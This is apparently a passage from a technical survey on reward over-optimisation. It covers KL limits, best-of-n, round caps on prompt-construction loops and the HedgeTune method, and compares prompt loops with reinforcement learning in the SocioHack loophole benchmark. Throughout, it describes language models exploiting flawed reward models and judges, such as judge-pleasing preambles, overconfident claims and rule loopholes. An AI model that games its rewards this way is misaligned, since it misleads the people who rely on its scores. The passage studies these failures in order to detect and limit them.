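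Measuring the divergence can also be difficult. For a saved prompt, a developer can sample answers with the new prompt and average how much more probable each answer is under that prompt than under the old one. This requires the model's probabilities, which a hosted model may not provide. The divergence is even harder to measure for a loop that writes a new prompt for every question and then selects among the answers.

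The formula assumes that errors have a fixed range, but as Mroueh notes, most reward models have no built-in maximum score. Kwa and colleagues show what can go wrong without one when scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rare but much less rare than in a normal distribution. Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t², so the base model produces a score above 1,000 once in a million answers. Raising that chance to 1% adds about 10 points or more to the average proxy reward, with a KL divergence from the base model of only 0.08 nats. Getting the same gain from scores above a million requires a probability of only 1 in 100,000 and a divergence of about 0.00015 nats.

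The average proxy reward can therefore become arbitrarily large while the KL divergence approaches zero. If the extreme scores are all errors, the true reward hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. They also prove that it cannot happen with light-tailed scores, because the possible gain then shrinks to zero along with the KL divergence.

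They tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, on thousands of random or generated texts, and the scores appeared to be light-tailed. They also searched directly for text that the larger model would overrate. A policy that produced the best text they found 1% of the time would be about 13 nats from the original model and would raise the average score by only about 0.02 points. Ordinary selection raises the score far more per nat. The extreme case therefore looks unlikely for these two models, but other reward models may differ, and light tails don't prevent moderate errors on common outputs.

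### Larger sets of policies and nearer exploits

A policy here is any rule that gives probabilities to outputs, such as a model with a particular prompt. Wahi compares optimisation methods by the set of policies each can reach. If one method's set contains another's, its largest possible proxy gap is at least as large. For example, prompts of up to 500 tokens include all those of up to 50, so raising the limit from 50 to 500 can increase the largest possible gap or leave it unchanged, but cannot reduce it.

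Training the weights does not necessarily carry a greater risk than changing the prompt. Its worst-case risk would be greater if training could reproduce every policy that a prompt can produce, but Wahi notes that this has to be shown for the model and training method in question. Even then, the optimiser might not find the worst policy, and a loop that changes the prompt can quickly find an exploit that training never discovers.

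A set that reaches further is not necessarily more exploitable either. Wahi gives an example with three outputs, each with a base probability of one third. All three have a true reward of 0, but the proxy gives the second output a 1. One method can either keep the base model or move to the "far" policy below, while another can either keep the base model or move to the "near" policy.

| Policy | Output 1 | Output 2 (overrated) | Output 3 | KL from base (nats) | Proxy gap |
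|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Far | 0.700 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.280 | 0.150 |
| Near | 0.333 | 0.400 | 0.267 | 0.013 | 0.400 |

The far policy moves about 21 times as far, but its gap is smaller because it moves away from the overrated output. The true reward is 0 throughout, so the example is about exploitability, not a loss of quality.

### Five outputs and two flawed scorers

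Wahi's larger illustration does include losses of quality. It compares two proxies that have the same maximum error but make their errors in different places. It is an exact calculation on a toy model, not an experiment on language models.

| Output | Base probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
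| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates d and e, which the base model rarely produces. Proxy B overrates a, the worst and most common output. The largest error is 0.9 for both proxies. The base model's average true reward is 0.3085.

Wahi represents a limited prompt with a rule called bounded conditioning, which multiplies the probability of each output by exp(t · f) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The values of f for outputs a to e are −1, 0, 1, 1.5 and 2. A budget keeps t between −2 and 2, and the rule uses the t that gives the highest proxy reward, which is 2 for proxy A and −2 for proxy B.

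The table shows the average true reward. The figures for particular values of n follow from Wahi's formula for best-of-n.

| Method | Proxy A (errors on rare outputs) | Proxy B (error on a common output) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.309 | 0.309 |
| Bounded conditioning | 0.603 | 0.042 |
| Best-of-5 | 0.654 | 0.026 |
| Best-of-100 | 0.290 | 0.000 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 0.102 | 0.000 |

Under proxy A, limited reach helps in the way its supporters hope. Bounded conditioning raises the probability of the best output, c, from 16% to 47%, but raises the probability of e only to 11%. With best-of-n, the true reward peaks at 0.680 when n = 8, then falls toward 0.100 as n grows and the candidates almost always include e.

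The protection depends on the budget. Under bounded conditioning, the true reward has already fallen slightly from its peak of 0.607 by t = 2. With a budget of 4, the same rule would end with a true reward of about 0.40.

Under proxy B, the budget gives no useful protection. Bounded conditioning raises the probability of a from 50% to 92%, and the true reward falls to 0.042. Best-of-n lowers the true reward from the first extra draw, to 0.179 at n = 2.

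Bounded conditioning moves the model by a KL divergence of 1.22 nats under proxy A and nearly doubles the true reward, but under proxy B it moves the model only 0.44 nats and removes most of the true reward. A developer who monitored only KL divergence would therefore worry more about proxy A, even though the harm occurs under proxy B.

The toy model shows by counterexample that a limit on how far a frozen model can be moved cannot alone guarantee safety, because the result also depends on where the reward model's errors are. It cannot show how often real reward models resemble proxy A or proxy B. Real prompts need not follow its conditioning rule, and its budget does not correspond to any number of tokens or edits.

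### Errors near the base model and far from it

Staying close to the base model protects against reward-model errors on text the base model rarely produces, such as high scores for gibberish. Best-of-n with a small n would almost never sample gibberish.

Staying close to the frozen model does not protect against the reward model's errors on text that the frozen model already writes, such as long answers, confident claims and agreement with the user, because a small shift is enough to produce more of that text.

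A developer can look for these nearby errors before optimising by scoring ordinary answers from the base model and asking people to check the highest-scoring ones. Output a would show up under proxy B almost immediately. Rarer exploits are easier to miss. An output with a probability of 0.5% has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 200 answers.

A prompt-construction loop also changes which errors the model is likely to make. If a new prompt raises the share of answers containing an exploit from 1% to 10%, the next round starts from a model that writes the exploit regularly. The developer would have to repeat the check on answers to the new prompt, because a check on the original model would no longer describe the answers the loop is sampling.

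## What a cap on the number of rounds does

Each round of a prompt-construction loop starts from the previous round's prompt, so an exploit can become more common with each round. A cap limits how many times this can happen. It also limits compute, which may be reason enough to set one. Whether it also protects against over-optimisation depends on when in the run the true reward starts to fall.

### Early stopping without a validation set

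The case for a cap comes from early stopping, a standard precaution in training neural networks. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, describes overfitting as training past the signal in the data and into the noise. To stop in time, developers keep back some examples as a validation set, test the network on them after each pass through the training data, and end training when the results show overfitting.

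A cap stops the loop early but has no validation set, and nothing that happens during the run changes it. The cap therefore protects against over-optimisation only under these assumptions:

- Optimisation grows with the number of rounds.
- The true reward rises before it falls.
- The cap ends the loop before the true reward has passed its peak, or soon afterwards.

Optimisation usually increases with the number of rounds, but TPO's proxy reward rose most in the first of its five rounds. A cap of one round would still have allowed that increase.

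### How a rare exploit can compound

An invented example shows why the number of rounds could matter a lot. Suppose a frozen model produces a certain exploit once in 1,000 samples, and the loop draws five samples per round, counting the first batch as round one. Suppose also that the exploit's probability doubles each round because the loop puts earlier outputs that resemble it into the prompt. For example, a reward model that gives confident answers higher scores might select slightly more confident answers each round, until the language model states a guess as fact.

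The probability per sample in round t is then 0.001 · 2ᵗ⁻¹. The chance that the exploit has appeared at least once by round T is

1 − ∏ (1 − 0.001 · 2ᵗ⁻¹)⁵

with the product running from t = 1 to T. This is about 14% after five rounds and 99.8% after ten. The same number of independent draws from the original prompt would produce the exploit with a chance of only 2.5% and 4.9%.

The result depends heavily on the growth rate:

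| Growth in probability per round | After 2 rounds | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (independent draws) | 1.0% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| 1.5 times | 1.2% | 6.4% | 44% |
| 2 times | 1.5% | 14% | 99.8% |
| 3 times | 2.0% | 46% | over 99.9% |

This table is a good argument for a very low cap. After two rounds, the chance is between 1% and 2% whatever the growth rate, so a developer does not need to know the rate. After five rounds, the chance depends heavily on the rate.

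The doubling in this example is an assumption, and it would have to slow down eventually because a probability cannot exceed 1. The example also leaves out the possibility that the exploit appears without reaching the user. If the loop returns the best output in its cache, the user receives the exploit only if the reward model scores it highest.

The cap's benefit also depends on the exploit being rare at the start. If the model produces it in 10% of samples, the first batch of five contains it 41% of the time. No cap on rounds can help in those cases, because the loop has not yet rewritten the prompt.

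### When the true reward has a single peak

Khalaf and colleagues studied when the true reward rises before it falls. They considered methods with one setting, θ, that controls how strongly the method optimises the proxy reward. In best-of-n, θ is the number of draws, n. The hacking threshold is the value of θ at which the expected true reward peaks.

To put all reward models on the same scale, they replace each proxy score with its percentile u among the base model's answers. Their theorem concludes that, as θ increases, the expected true reward either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. It has these conditions:

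- Increasing θ makes higher-scoring answers more likely relative to lower-scoring ones.
- The higher an answer's score, the larger the proportional change in its probability when θ increases.
- The true reward is bounded, meaning that it has a lowest and a highest possible value.

Best-of-n meets the conditions on θ. So does Best-of-Poisson, a variant by Khalaf and colleagues that draws a random number of answers. They then distinguish four regimes, according to how the true reward changes with the proxy score among the lowest-scoring and the highest-scoring answers:

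| Regime | Among the lowest-scoring answers | Among the highest-scoring answers | Effect of more optimisation on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rises with the score | Rises with the score | Rises throughout |
| Reward hacking | Rises with the score | Falls with the score | Rises, then falls |
| Reward grokking | Falls with the score | Rises with the score | Falls, then recovers |
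| Immediate decline | Falls with the score | Falls with the score | Falls throughout |

In this table, "reward hacking" means over-optimisation, the only regime in which stopping at an intermediate point gives the best result. If the true reward improves throughout, stopping early gives up gains. If it falls and then recovers, a low cap can end the search near the reward's lowest point. If it falls throughout, it is best not to optimise at all.

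One of their invented examples shows how the peak arises. The true reward is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), which is highest at about the 92nd percentile of the proxy score and zero at the very top. They scale it so that the best answer is worth 1. The expected true reward under best-of-n is then proportional to n / ((n + 12)(n + 13)):

| n | 1 | 5 | 12 or 13 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected true reward | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

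If the exponent is p instead of 12, the peak is at n = √(p(p + 1)). With p = 0.5, this gives 0.87, which is less than a single draw. The true reward still rises with the score among the lowest-scoring answers, as the reward hacking regime requires, but it starts to fall so soon that even a second draw makes the expected result worse. A rise followed by a fall therefore doesn't guarantee that some amount of optimisation is safe.

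The theorem also needs a stronger condition than a bounded true reward. Suppose the true reward is 0 for answers below the 90th percentile, 1 between the 90th and the 99th, 0 again up to the 99.99th, and 1 above that. Best-of-n then has an expected true reward of 0.09 with one draw, 0.70 with 30, 0.10 with 1,000 and 0.95 with 30,000. The expected true reward changes direction twice, although the example meets every condition in the list. The proof applies a result about functions that do not depend on θ to a function that does.

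For best-of-n, the conclusion does hold if the true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. This is plausible for a reward model with one main fault. A reward model with several faults, each affecting a different range of scores, could produce several peaks.

### Finding the threshold with HedgeTune

Khalaf and colleagues also developed HedgeTune, an algorithm that finds the hacking threshold from data. It works as follows:

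1. The developer collects a set of answers and obtains both a proxy reward and a true reward for each.
2. HedgeTune converts the proxy rewards to percentiles.
3. For a trial value of θ, it estimates the slope of the expected true reward, which shows whether slightly more optimisation would help or harm.
4. It searches for the value of θ at which the slope is zero, using a standard method such as bisection.
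5. For best-of-n, it rounds this value to a whole number of draws.

The slope for best-of-n is zero when

∫ r(u) · (1 + n log u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

where r(u) is the true reward at percentile u and the integral runs from 0 to 1. The term 1 + n log u is positive for high percentiles and negative for low ones. With n = 12, it changes sign at about the 92nd percentile, so a further draw moves probability from answers below that point to answers above it. At the threshold, this exchange no longer improves the expected true reward.

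A zero slope can also mark a minimum, and if the curve has several peaks, the search may find one that isn't the highest. A developer who has the data can check for both problems by plotting the whole curve.

Khalaf and colleagues used HedgeTune to find the peaks for best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson under their artificial proxy, which misleads only among the highest-scoring of 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post. They also tested soft best-of-n, which picks one of the n summaries at random but gives higher-scoring ones a better chance. A temperature setting controls how strongly it favours them. Even when the proxy was wrong about only the top 5% of summaries, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen temperature achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n, starting at about 50 draws.

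A more realistic experiment used proxy reward models with 44 million parameters, trained on between 10,000 and 80,000 preference comparisons, and 12,600 answers to each prompt. In some runs, 25% of the comparisons had the wrong label. A separate reward model trained on human preferences supplied the true reward. When over-optimisation occurred, limiting n or tuning soft best-of-n kept the true reward near its peak. When the proxy always disagreed with the true reward, ignoring the proxy and sampling from the base model worked best.

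Khalaf and colleagues report similar benefits on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, another set of difficult questions, using reward models with up to 8 billion parameters, so the improvement is not limited to very small reward models.

HedgeTune does not need access to the language model's probabilities, and the developer only has to run it once for a given setup, but it does need some true rewards. Wang and colleagues also need these in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, where they use a small set of trusted or verifiable samples to decide how much weight to give each reward model. A developer who caps the rounds at two without collecting such data has no comparable evidence that two is the right number.

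The theorem and HedgeTune also apply only to methods that select among samples from a fixed distribution. Drawing more answers in best-of-n does not change how good the answers at the 95th percentile of scores are, but a new prompt in a prompt-construction loop can. Answers at that percentile might at first score well because their explanations are clear, and later because their claims are confident. Calibration data from the original prompt would not describe the later answers.

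The theorem also requires that an increase in θ make high-scoring answers more likely, and a further round does not always do this. The average score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell over successive rounds of TPO. A developer can still measure the true reward after each round on a sample of questions and choose the cap from the results. The sample then serves as the validation set does in ordinary early stopping, but the experiment tests only that particular loop, and the theorem does not guarantee that the true reward will have a single peak.

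### Where the peak occurs in prompt loops

The best number of rounds can differ even between similar runs. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) records the validation accuracy of optimised prompts from round to round. The examples below, all in percentages, cover problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, and PUPA, a privacy benchmark.

| Benchmark and model | Original prompt | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
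|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, GPT-4.1 Mini | 62.5 | 68.8 | 65.6 | 59.4 |
| PUPA, GPT-4o mini | 40.0 | 56.7 | 63.3 | 53.3 |
| PUPA, GPT-4.1 Mini | 46.7 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 70.0 |

The peak comes after one round in the first run, two in the second and three in the third, so no single cap would have been best for all three. A cap of three rounds would have left the AIME prompt worse than the original, and a cap of one would have given up 6.7 points in each of the PUPA runs.

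Some of this variation is probably chance. Judging by how many answers changed, the validation sets seem to contain only about 30 items, so one item is worth roughly three points. But across the wider set of results, 6 of 20 rounds lowered validation accuracy. The scores came from labelled data, so a flawed reward model does not explain these declines. A loop can therefore run too long even with a reliable scorer, because the rewriting itself can make a prompt worse.

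With more rounds, performance can also rise and fall several times. *MoPrO-SD* (2026) optimised prompts for stance detection, the task of deciding whether a text supports or opposes something. Over ten rounds, most models improved early, while later gains were smaller and less steady. Some runs dropped sharply and then recovered. Individual runs fluctuate by chance, so the average could still have a single peak, but a developer who looks at only one run could mistake a temporary drop for the hacking threshold.

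The measure of success can also affect where the peak appears. In *HeuriGym* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote programs for optimisation problems and revised them using feedback. The average quality of its solutions was 0.729 after one round, 0.731 after five and 0.670 after ten. The pass rate was 0.619, 0.606 and 0.647 after the same rounds, so it was highest after ten, when quality was lowest. An index that combined the two barely changed. Whether ten rounds were too many depends on how much a developer values quality compared with the pass rate.

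When the judge is flawed, the best cap can also depend on the model. In the essay-editing experiment, a cap of four steps would have avoided the final decline with GPT-3.5 but could have missed some of the later improvement with GPT-4.

### Ways that a cap can fail

A cap on rounds does not limit samples per round. Suppose again that an exploit appears once in 1,000 samples. A single round of 1,000 samples has a 63% chance of producing it. A single round of 156 samples has about the same chance as five doubling rounds of five samples each. A developer who wants to limit selection has to cap both the number of rounds and the samples per round. A cap on total scorer calls is better than a cap on rounds alone, but it does not distinguish independent draws from draws that build on earlier ones.

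Users can also run a capped loop repeatedly. In the doubling example, a two-round run produces the exploit about 1.5% of the time. A user who runs it 20 times and keeps the highest-scoring answer has a 26% chance of getting the exploit, if it outscores everything else. If the user instead pastes the best answer from each run into the next prompt, progress accumulates, so five runs amount to ten rounds and have a 99.8% chance of producing the exploit.

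A persistent prompt has the same effect without any action by the user. Suppose a scheduled job improves a saved prompt for up to three rounds every night, starting from the previous night's result. It can complete 90 rounds in a 30-day month. To prevent this, the developer would have to cap the total number of rounds since the last independent check, or start each night from the original prompt.

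*Regimes* (2026) describes a loop that kept accepting changes after it had stopped making clear progress. The loop tested each change to a question-answering system on held-out questions and kept it if accuracy did not fall. In one run, it accepted five changes in a row:

| Accepted change | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that became right | 7 | 9 | 13 | 5 | 7 |
| Right answers that became wrong | 6 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
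| Change in accuracy | +0.01 | +0.07 | +0.09 | 0.00 | +0.01 |

The second and third changes were clear improvements, but chance could easily explain the other three. *Regimes* attributes the problem to a threshold of zero and suggests stopping when successive gains are no larger than the noise, though this remains a hypothesis. The later changes did not undo the earlier gains. If the scores came from a biased judge instead of known answers, the same rule would also accept changes that raised the score by exploiting the judge.

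A cap of any size helps little when the proxy reward is wrong from the first round, as in Khalaf and colleagues' immediate decline regime, because the true reward has no early gains for the cap to preserve.

Developers sometimes replace a fixed cap with a rule that stops the loop when the score levels off. *MAPRO* (2025), a method for optimising the prompts of several cooperating agents, stops when no recent round (for example, none of the last three) has improved the best validation score by more than a small tolerance. This saves computation and is sensible when the score is reliable, but if the score is wrong, the loop can continue long after the true reward has started to fall.

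The example about stale bread shows the problem if we treat its four sample sizes as successive rounds. The average proxy reward rises by 1.7, then 0.8, then 0.5. A rule that ends the loop at the first gain of 0.5 or less would end it only after the last round, when the average true reward is 4.0, down from 5.0 at the start and 5.8 at its peak. The proxy levels off here only because the loop returns the overrated answer every time and has nothing higher to select.

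Similar stopping rules work better if they use an independent measure. *From Tool to Teammate* (2026), a paper on prompts for labelling educational dialogues, suggests that further refinement is unlikely to help after two rounds in a row with little improvement in agreement. It also recommends choosing the version that performs best on held-out data instead of assuming the latest is best.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) stops training when a detector finds signs of reward hacking. With an ordinary reward model, this improved the win rate substantially, and by more than a KL penalty did. The experiment trained the model's weights rather than testing prompt loops, and it used GPT-4 as the evaluator. Still, it suggests that a stopping rule can work without human ratings during the run, provided that it uses a different signal from the reward being optimised.

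### Why the shifts of successive rounds do not add up

A developer might try to set a cap by measuring the KL divergence of each round and stopping when the sum reaches a limit. This can greatly underestimate how far the loop has moved the outputs. Write πₜ for the distribution of outputs in round t, and let π₀ be the starting distribution. The total divergence after T rounds is

KL(π_T ‖ π₀) = Σₜ Σ_y π_T(y) · log [πₜ(y) / πₜ₋₁(y)]

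The divergence of a single round averages the same logarithm over the outputs of that round, πₜ, instead of the final outputs, π_T. An exploit that is still rare in an early round therefore contributes very little to that round's divergence. If the exploit is common by the end, the average over the final outputs weights every earlier increase in its probability by its higher final frequency.

In the doubling example, the exploit's probability rises from 0.1% in round one to 51.2% in round ten. If nothing else changes, the nine increases have these divergences:

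| Exploit's probability | Divergence of the step (nats) |
|---|---|
| From 0.1% to 1.6% (four doublings) | 0.006 in total |
| From 1.6% to 12.8% (three doublings) | 0.046 in total |
| From 12.8% to 25.6% | 0.059 |
| From 25.6% to 51.2% | 0.149 |
| Sum of the nine steps | 0.26 |
| Direct divergence from 0.1% to 51.2% | 2.84 |

The direct divergence is about 11 times the sum. A developer with a total limit of 0.5 nats would see no reason to stop, although more than half of the outputs would now contain the exploit.

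The sum can also overstate the total change. Suppose one round changes the probabilities of two equally likely answers to 90% and 10%, and the next round changes them back. The divergences are 0.37 and 0.51 nats, which add up to 0.88 even though the final distribution is the same as the original. To measure the total change, the developer has to compare the loop's current outputs directly with those of the original prompt.

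### What a low cap gives up

When the reward is sound, a low cap can prevent real improvement. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* reports a run on IFBench, an instruction-following test, in which GPT-4o mini's validation accuracy rose from 36.8% to 52.6% after one round and 68.4% after two. A cap of one round would have given up half of the gain.

Stopping too soon also lowered the accuracy of an image model in *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The model repeatedly checks and repairs its own images and decides when to stop. Accuracy rose through three rounds when training penalised it for stopping on a wrong image. Another version also received a bonus for stopping on a correct image and a penalty for editing one. It learned to stop too early, and its final accuracy was 79 instead of 82. It had declared 112 of its 116 failed images finished.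 The experimenters trained this model's weights, so the size of the loss may not carry over to frozen models, but frozen models also produce some outputs that need another attempt.

The gains from further rounds are often small, however. *Prompt Smart, Pay Less* (2025) compared 5, 10 and 15 rounds of several prompt-optimisation methods, with one run per setting. Going from 5 rounds to 10 or 15 typically doubled or tripled the cost, while test scores sometimes levelled off or fell. On mathematics, TPO's heavier setting added only 0.6 points to the gain from two rounds. In these cases a low cap saved money with little loss in performance, though it did not address errors in the reward.

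A fixed cap also sets the same limit for every answer, although some need more revision than others. *Feedback Over Form* (2026) studied small language models that wrote programs and revised them using the results of running the code. When every program went through every round, most rounds broke more programs than they fixed. In one setup, the net losses over three rounds were 6, 7 and 22 programs. When the system stopped revising each program once it worked and continued with the others, the number of solved problems rose with further rounds.

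Stopping each answer separately can keep gains that a uniform cap would lose, but it requires a trustworthy sign that an answer is finished, such as code that runs correctly. A high score from a flawed reward model is not trustworthy enough. A system that stopped at the first high score would accept an answer that exploited the reward model's flaws, and would keep revising a correct answer that the reward model underrated.

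## Prompt loops and reinforcement learning under the same flawed reward

A capped loop with frozen weights can still exploit a flawed reward, so a developer choosing between such a loop and weight training needs to know which exploits the reward more on the same budget. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. Reinforcement learning found more loopholes than three frozen-weight methods in only one of the paper's three sets of tests.

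### The SocioHack environments

Their benchmark, SocioHack, simulates 72 rule-governed settings. Each has written rules and a rubric that awards or deducts points for outcomes. The rubric is a flawed reward because a plan can earn points by following the wording of the rules while defeating their purpose. The environments form three sets:

- **Historical:** 32 environments based on real regulations whose loopholes authorities later closed. Liu and colleagues removed the later amendments, which they call patches, and kept them as an answer key.
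- **Synthetic:** 20 environments that GPT-5.1 wrote around planted loopholes and human annotators refined.
- **Fictional:** the same 20 environments moved to invented worlds, with the same scoring and underlying rules.

A language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, reads the rules and the rubric and writes a plan to score as many points as possible. Its prompt does not mention loopholes. A second model, Gemini-3-flash, simulates the result by translating the plan into actions from a fixed list, working out their consequences from instructions hidden from the first model, and adding up the points. When a plan exploits a loophole, the system can write a patch that forbids it, so later plans need another way to score points.

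Each method could sample 60 plans per environment:

- Best-of-n drew all 60 from the original prompt. The evaluation counted every loophole among them, not only one in the highest-scoring plan.
- IterPrompt kept the model frozen and added the new patches to its prompt after each iteration.
- EvoPrompt kept a pool of plans, picked pairs with a preference for high scores, and had a language model combine and alter them. The highest-scoring plans stayed in the pool.
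- Reinforcement learning ran ten iterations of six plans. It used the same growing list of patches as IterPrompt but also updated the weights.

The reinforcement learning algorithm was a variant of GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which samples a group of outputs for one prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. A plan that broke a patch received a reward of 0. A plan that complied received 0.5, or 1 if it beat the best score so far, plus up to 1 more for its rank within the group.

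IterPrompt adds only patches to its prompt, not scores, earlier plans or critiques, so the model learns what it may no longer do but not what earned points. Kaneko and Baldwin's models gained little when the scores were missing from their prompts. IterPrompt therefore doesn't represent prompt-construction loops well. EvoPrompt is closer to a loop such as TSAN because it puts high-scoring outputs back into the prompt.

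### How many loopholes each method found

The main measure is recall, the percentage of patches in the answer key whose loophole at least one plan exploited, averaged over the environments:

| Method | Weights | Historical | Synthetic | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Frozen | 53.75 | 44.15 | 60.60 |
| IterPrompt | Frozen | 42.81 | 46.46 | 50.92 |
| EvoPrompt | Frozen | 53.44 | 52.39 | 59.49 |
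| Reinforcement learning | Updated | 61.25 | 51.95 | 52.10 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that weight updates let the search reach weaknesses that the other methods miss. The Historical results support this, but the difference is modest. Best-of-n, which changed neither the weights nor the prompt, found about 88% as many loopholes as reinforcement learning.

On the Fictional set, best-of-n and EvoPrompt both had higher recall than reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues point out that these environments concentrate on a single planted loophole, so there is less to gain from adapting after each discovery. This could explain why reinforcement learning lost its lead, but not why it fell 8.5 points behind best-of-n. Moving the Synthetic environments to invented worlds raised best-of-n's recall by more than 16 points, which is larger than the gap between any two methods within either set. The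 tables have no error bars, so EvoPrompt's lead of 0.44 points on the Synthetic set could easily be chance.

For the Historical set, Liu and colleagues also report the recall of the first strategy each method found. Precision is the percentage of discovered strategies that match a patch in the answer key, and F1 combines precision with the full recall.

| Method | Recall of first strategy | Precision | F1 |
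|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 33.75 | 84.34 | 65.66 |
| IterPrompt | 31.87 | 79.32 | 55.61 |
| EvoPrompt | 43.44 | 78.73 | 63.67 |
| Reinforcement learning | 44.37 | 90.85 | 73.17 |

The first strategy is the most relevant to ordinary use, where nobody patches the reward after each exploit, so a method can keep using the first one that works. EvoPrompt and reinforcement learning were almost equal on this measure.

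Reinforcement learning already led IterPrompt by 12.5 points for the first strategy, and its final lead was 18.4 points. Both methods sample from the same untrained model during the first iteration, so weight updates can explain the early lead only in environments where the first discovery came after that iteration. Chance or other differences in procedure may explain the rest of the early lead.

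Liu and colleagues also extended training to 100 iterations in five Historical environments. In one of them, the run's highest score came at iteration 0, apparently before any weight update, so the untrained model could already write the highest-scoring plan.

The counts seem fairly reliable, since Gemini-3-flash, which matched strategies to patches, agreed with human annotators on 93 of 100 pairs. The choice of language model also mattered. With four other models, reinforcement learning reached a Historical recall of 46.25% to 51.88%, but Liu and colleagues report no frozen-weight baselines for those models.

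### Novelty and quality

A method can also find loopholes that are missing from the answer key. Liu and colleagues measure novelty as the percentage of a method's distinct, valid strategies that match no patch. Gemini-3-flash also rated the strategies from 1 to 4 for specificity, feasibility and severity of harm. The tables omit best-of-n.

| Set and method | Novelty (%) | Specificity | Feasibility | Severity |
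|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical, EvoPrompt | 10.9 | 2.150 | 1.914 | 2.947 |
| Historical, IterPrompt | 11.3 | 2.578 | 2.782 | 1.927 |
| Historical, reinforcement learning | 12.8 | 2.588 | 2.796 | 1.932 |
| Synthetic, EvoPrompt | 22.3 | 1.914 | 2.133 | 2.347 |
| Synthetic, IterPrompt | 28.5 | 2.116 | 2.037 | 1.894 |
| Synthetic, reinforcement learning | 34.2 | 2.417 | 2.220 | 1.896 |
| Fictional, EvoPrompt | 10.8 | 2.031 | 1.617 | 2.758 |
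| Fictional, IterPrompt | 24.9 | 2.625 | 1.715 | 1.657 |
| Fictional, reinforcement learning | 32.6 | 2.998 | 1.855 | 1.666 |

Reinforcement learning had the highest novelty in every set. However, a strategy that matches no patch may be a new loophole or just not work, and it lowers precision either way. The quality ratings help separate these cases, and on the Historical set they were nearly the same for reinforcement learning and IterPrompt.

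EvoPrompt's strategies received the highest ratings for severity in every set, but the lowest for specificity. Liu and colleagues attribute the low specificity ratings to invented institutional details. If they are right, EvoPrompt may have exploited the simulator as well as the rules, by keeping plans that earned points but would fail in practice. Freezing the model's weights would then have changed which errors EvoPrompt exploited without making its strategies less severe.

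### The 25-fold gap

SocioHack's most often cited result is that reinforcement learning's score was 25 times IterPrompt's. This comes from a single social-media environment, where IterPrompt's highest score was 720, which would put reinforcement learning at about 18,000. The rubric there awards a point for every 1,000 views, so the score can grow with the size of the simulated audience. Across the 32 Historical environments, reinforcement learning's recall was only 1.4 times IterPrompt's.

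Wahi likewise warns against treating the figure as a universal multiplier for how much reinforcement learning can hack rewards. A developer can also learn little from the gap about loops that show the model its scores, because IterPrompt does not show them.

### What training added

Penalising distance from the starting model did little to prevent loophole discovery. Liu and colleagues tested five strengths of KL penalty in three Historical environments. Average recall ranged from 0.67 to 0.73, compared with 0.70 without a penalty. This fits the earlier argument that a model can reach some exploits without moving far from its starting point.

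Training also carried over to new settings. After reinforcement learning on the Historical set alone, the best version of the model beat direct training on the Synthetic and Fictional sets by more than 15 points. Its recall was therefore about 67% or higher, above every frozen-weight method. The comparison favours training, because it uses the best of several saved versions and the model had probably seen far more than 60 plans. Still, a loop that discards its prompt after each answer cannot transfer a skill between environments in this way.

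### When the prompt loop is the stronger optimiser

GEPA, the prompt optimiser that Biddulph and Carroll used to study optimised prompts, points the other way. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, compared it with GRPO on tasks with ordinary performance measures. They count the budget in rollouts, where one rollout is a single run of the system on a task, including its evaluation. GEPA repeats these steps until it has used its budget:

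1. It picks a prompt from a pool. Only prompts that are the best so far on at least one validation example are eligible, and those that are best on more examples have a higher chance.
2. It runs the prompt on a few training tasks. An evaluator returns a score and written feedback, such as a compiler's error messages.
3. A language model reads the prompt, the outputs and the feedback, works out what went wrong, and rewrites the prompt.
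4. If the new prompt scores better on the same tasks, GEPA adds it to the pool and tests it on the validation examples.

GEPA can also merge two prompts from the pool. At the end, it returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

Agrawal and colleagues tested Qwen3 8B on six tasks, including mathematics, instruction following and questions that require several documents. GEPA outperformed GRPO by 6% on average and by up to 20%. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts, while GEPA used up to 35 times fewer, or as few as about 690. The 2026 conference version of *GEPA* reports gains of 6 percentage points on average and at most 19.

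The experiment contradicts the assumption that a loop with frozen weights must optimise weakly, though it did not measure reward hacking. If a loop gains more reward per sample than training does, it may also reach an exploit sooner when the reward is wrong. Written feedback such as a compiler's error message helps the model fix a program, but comments from a biased judge could make the problem worse by revealing what earns a high score. The compliance preamble that Wahi recorded, full of vocabulary that the judge scored highly, was an exploit of this kind.

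Training led on SocioHack's Historical set but lost to GEPA in the other study. Wahi suggests comparing methods by the behaviour they can produce, how efficiently they search for it, and how much information their feedback contains. Feedback is a likely reason for the different results, since IterPrompt received only a list of prohibitions, while GEPA received scores, outputs and explanations. The tasks, models and budgets also differed, so comparing the two studies does not isolate the cause.

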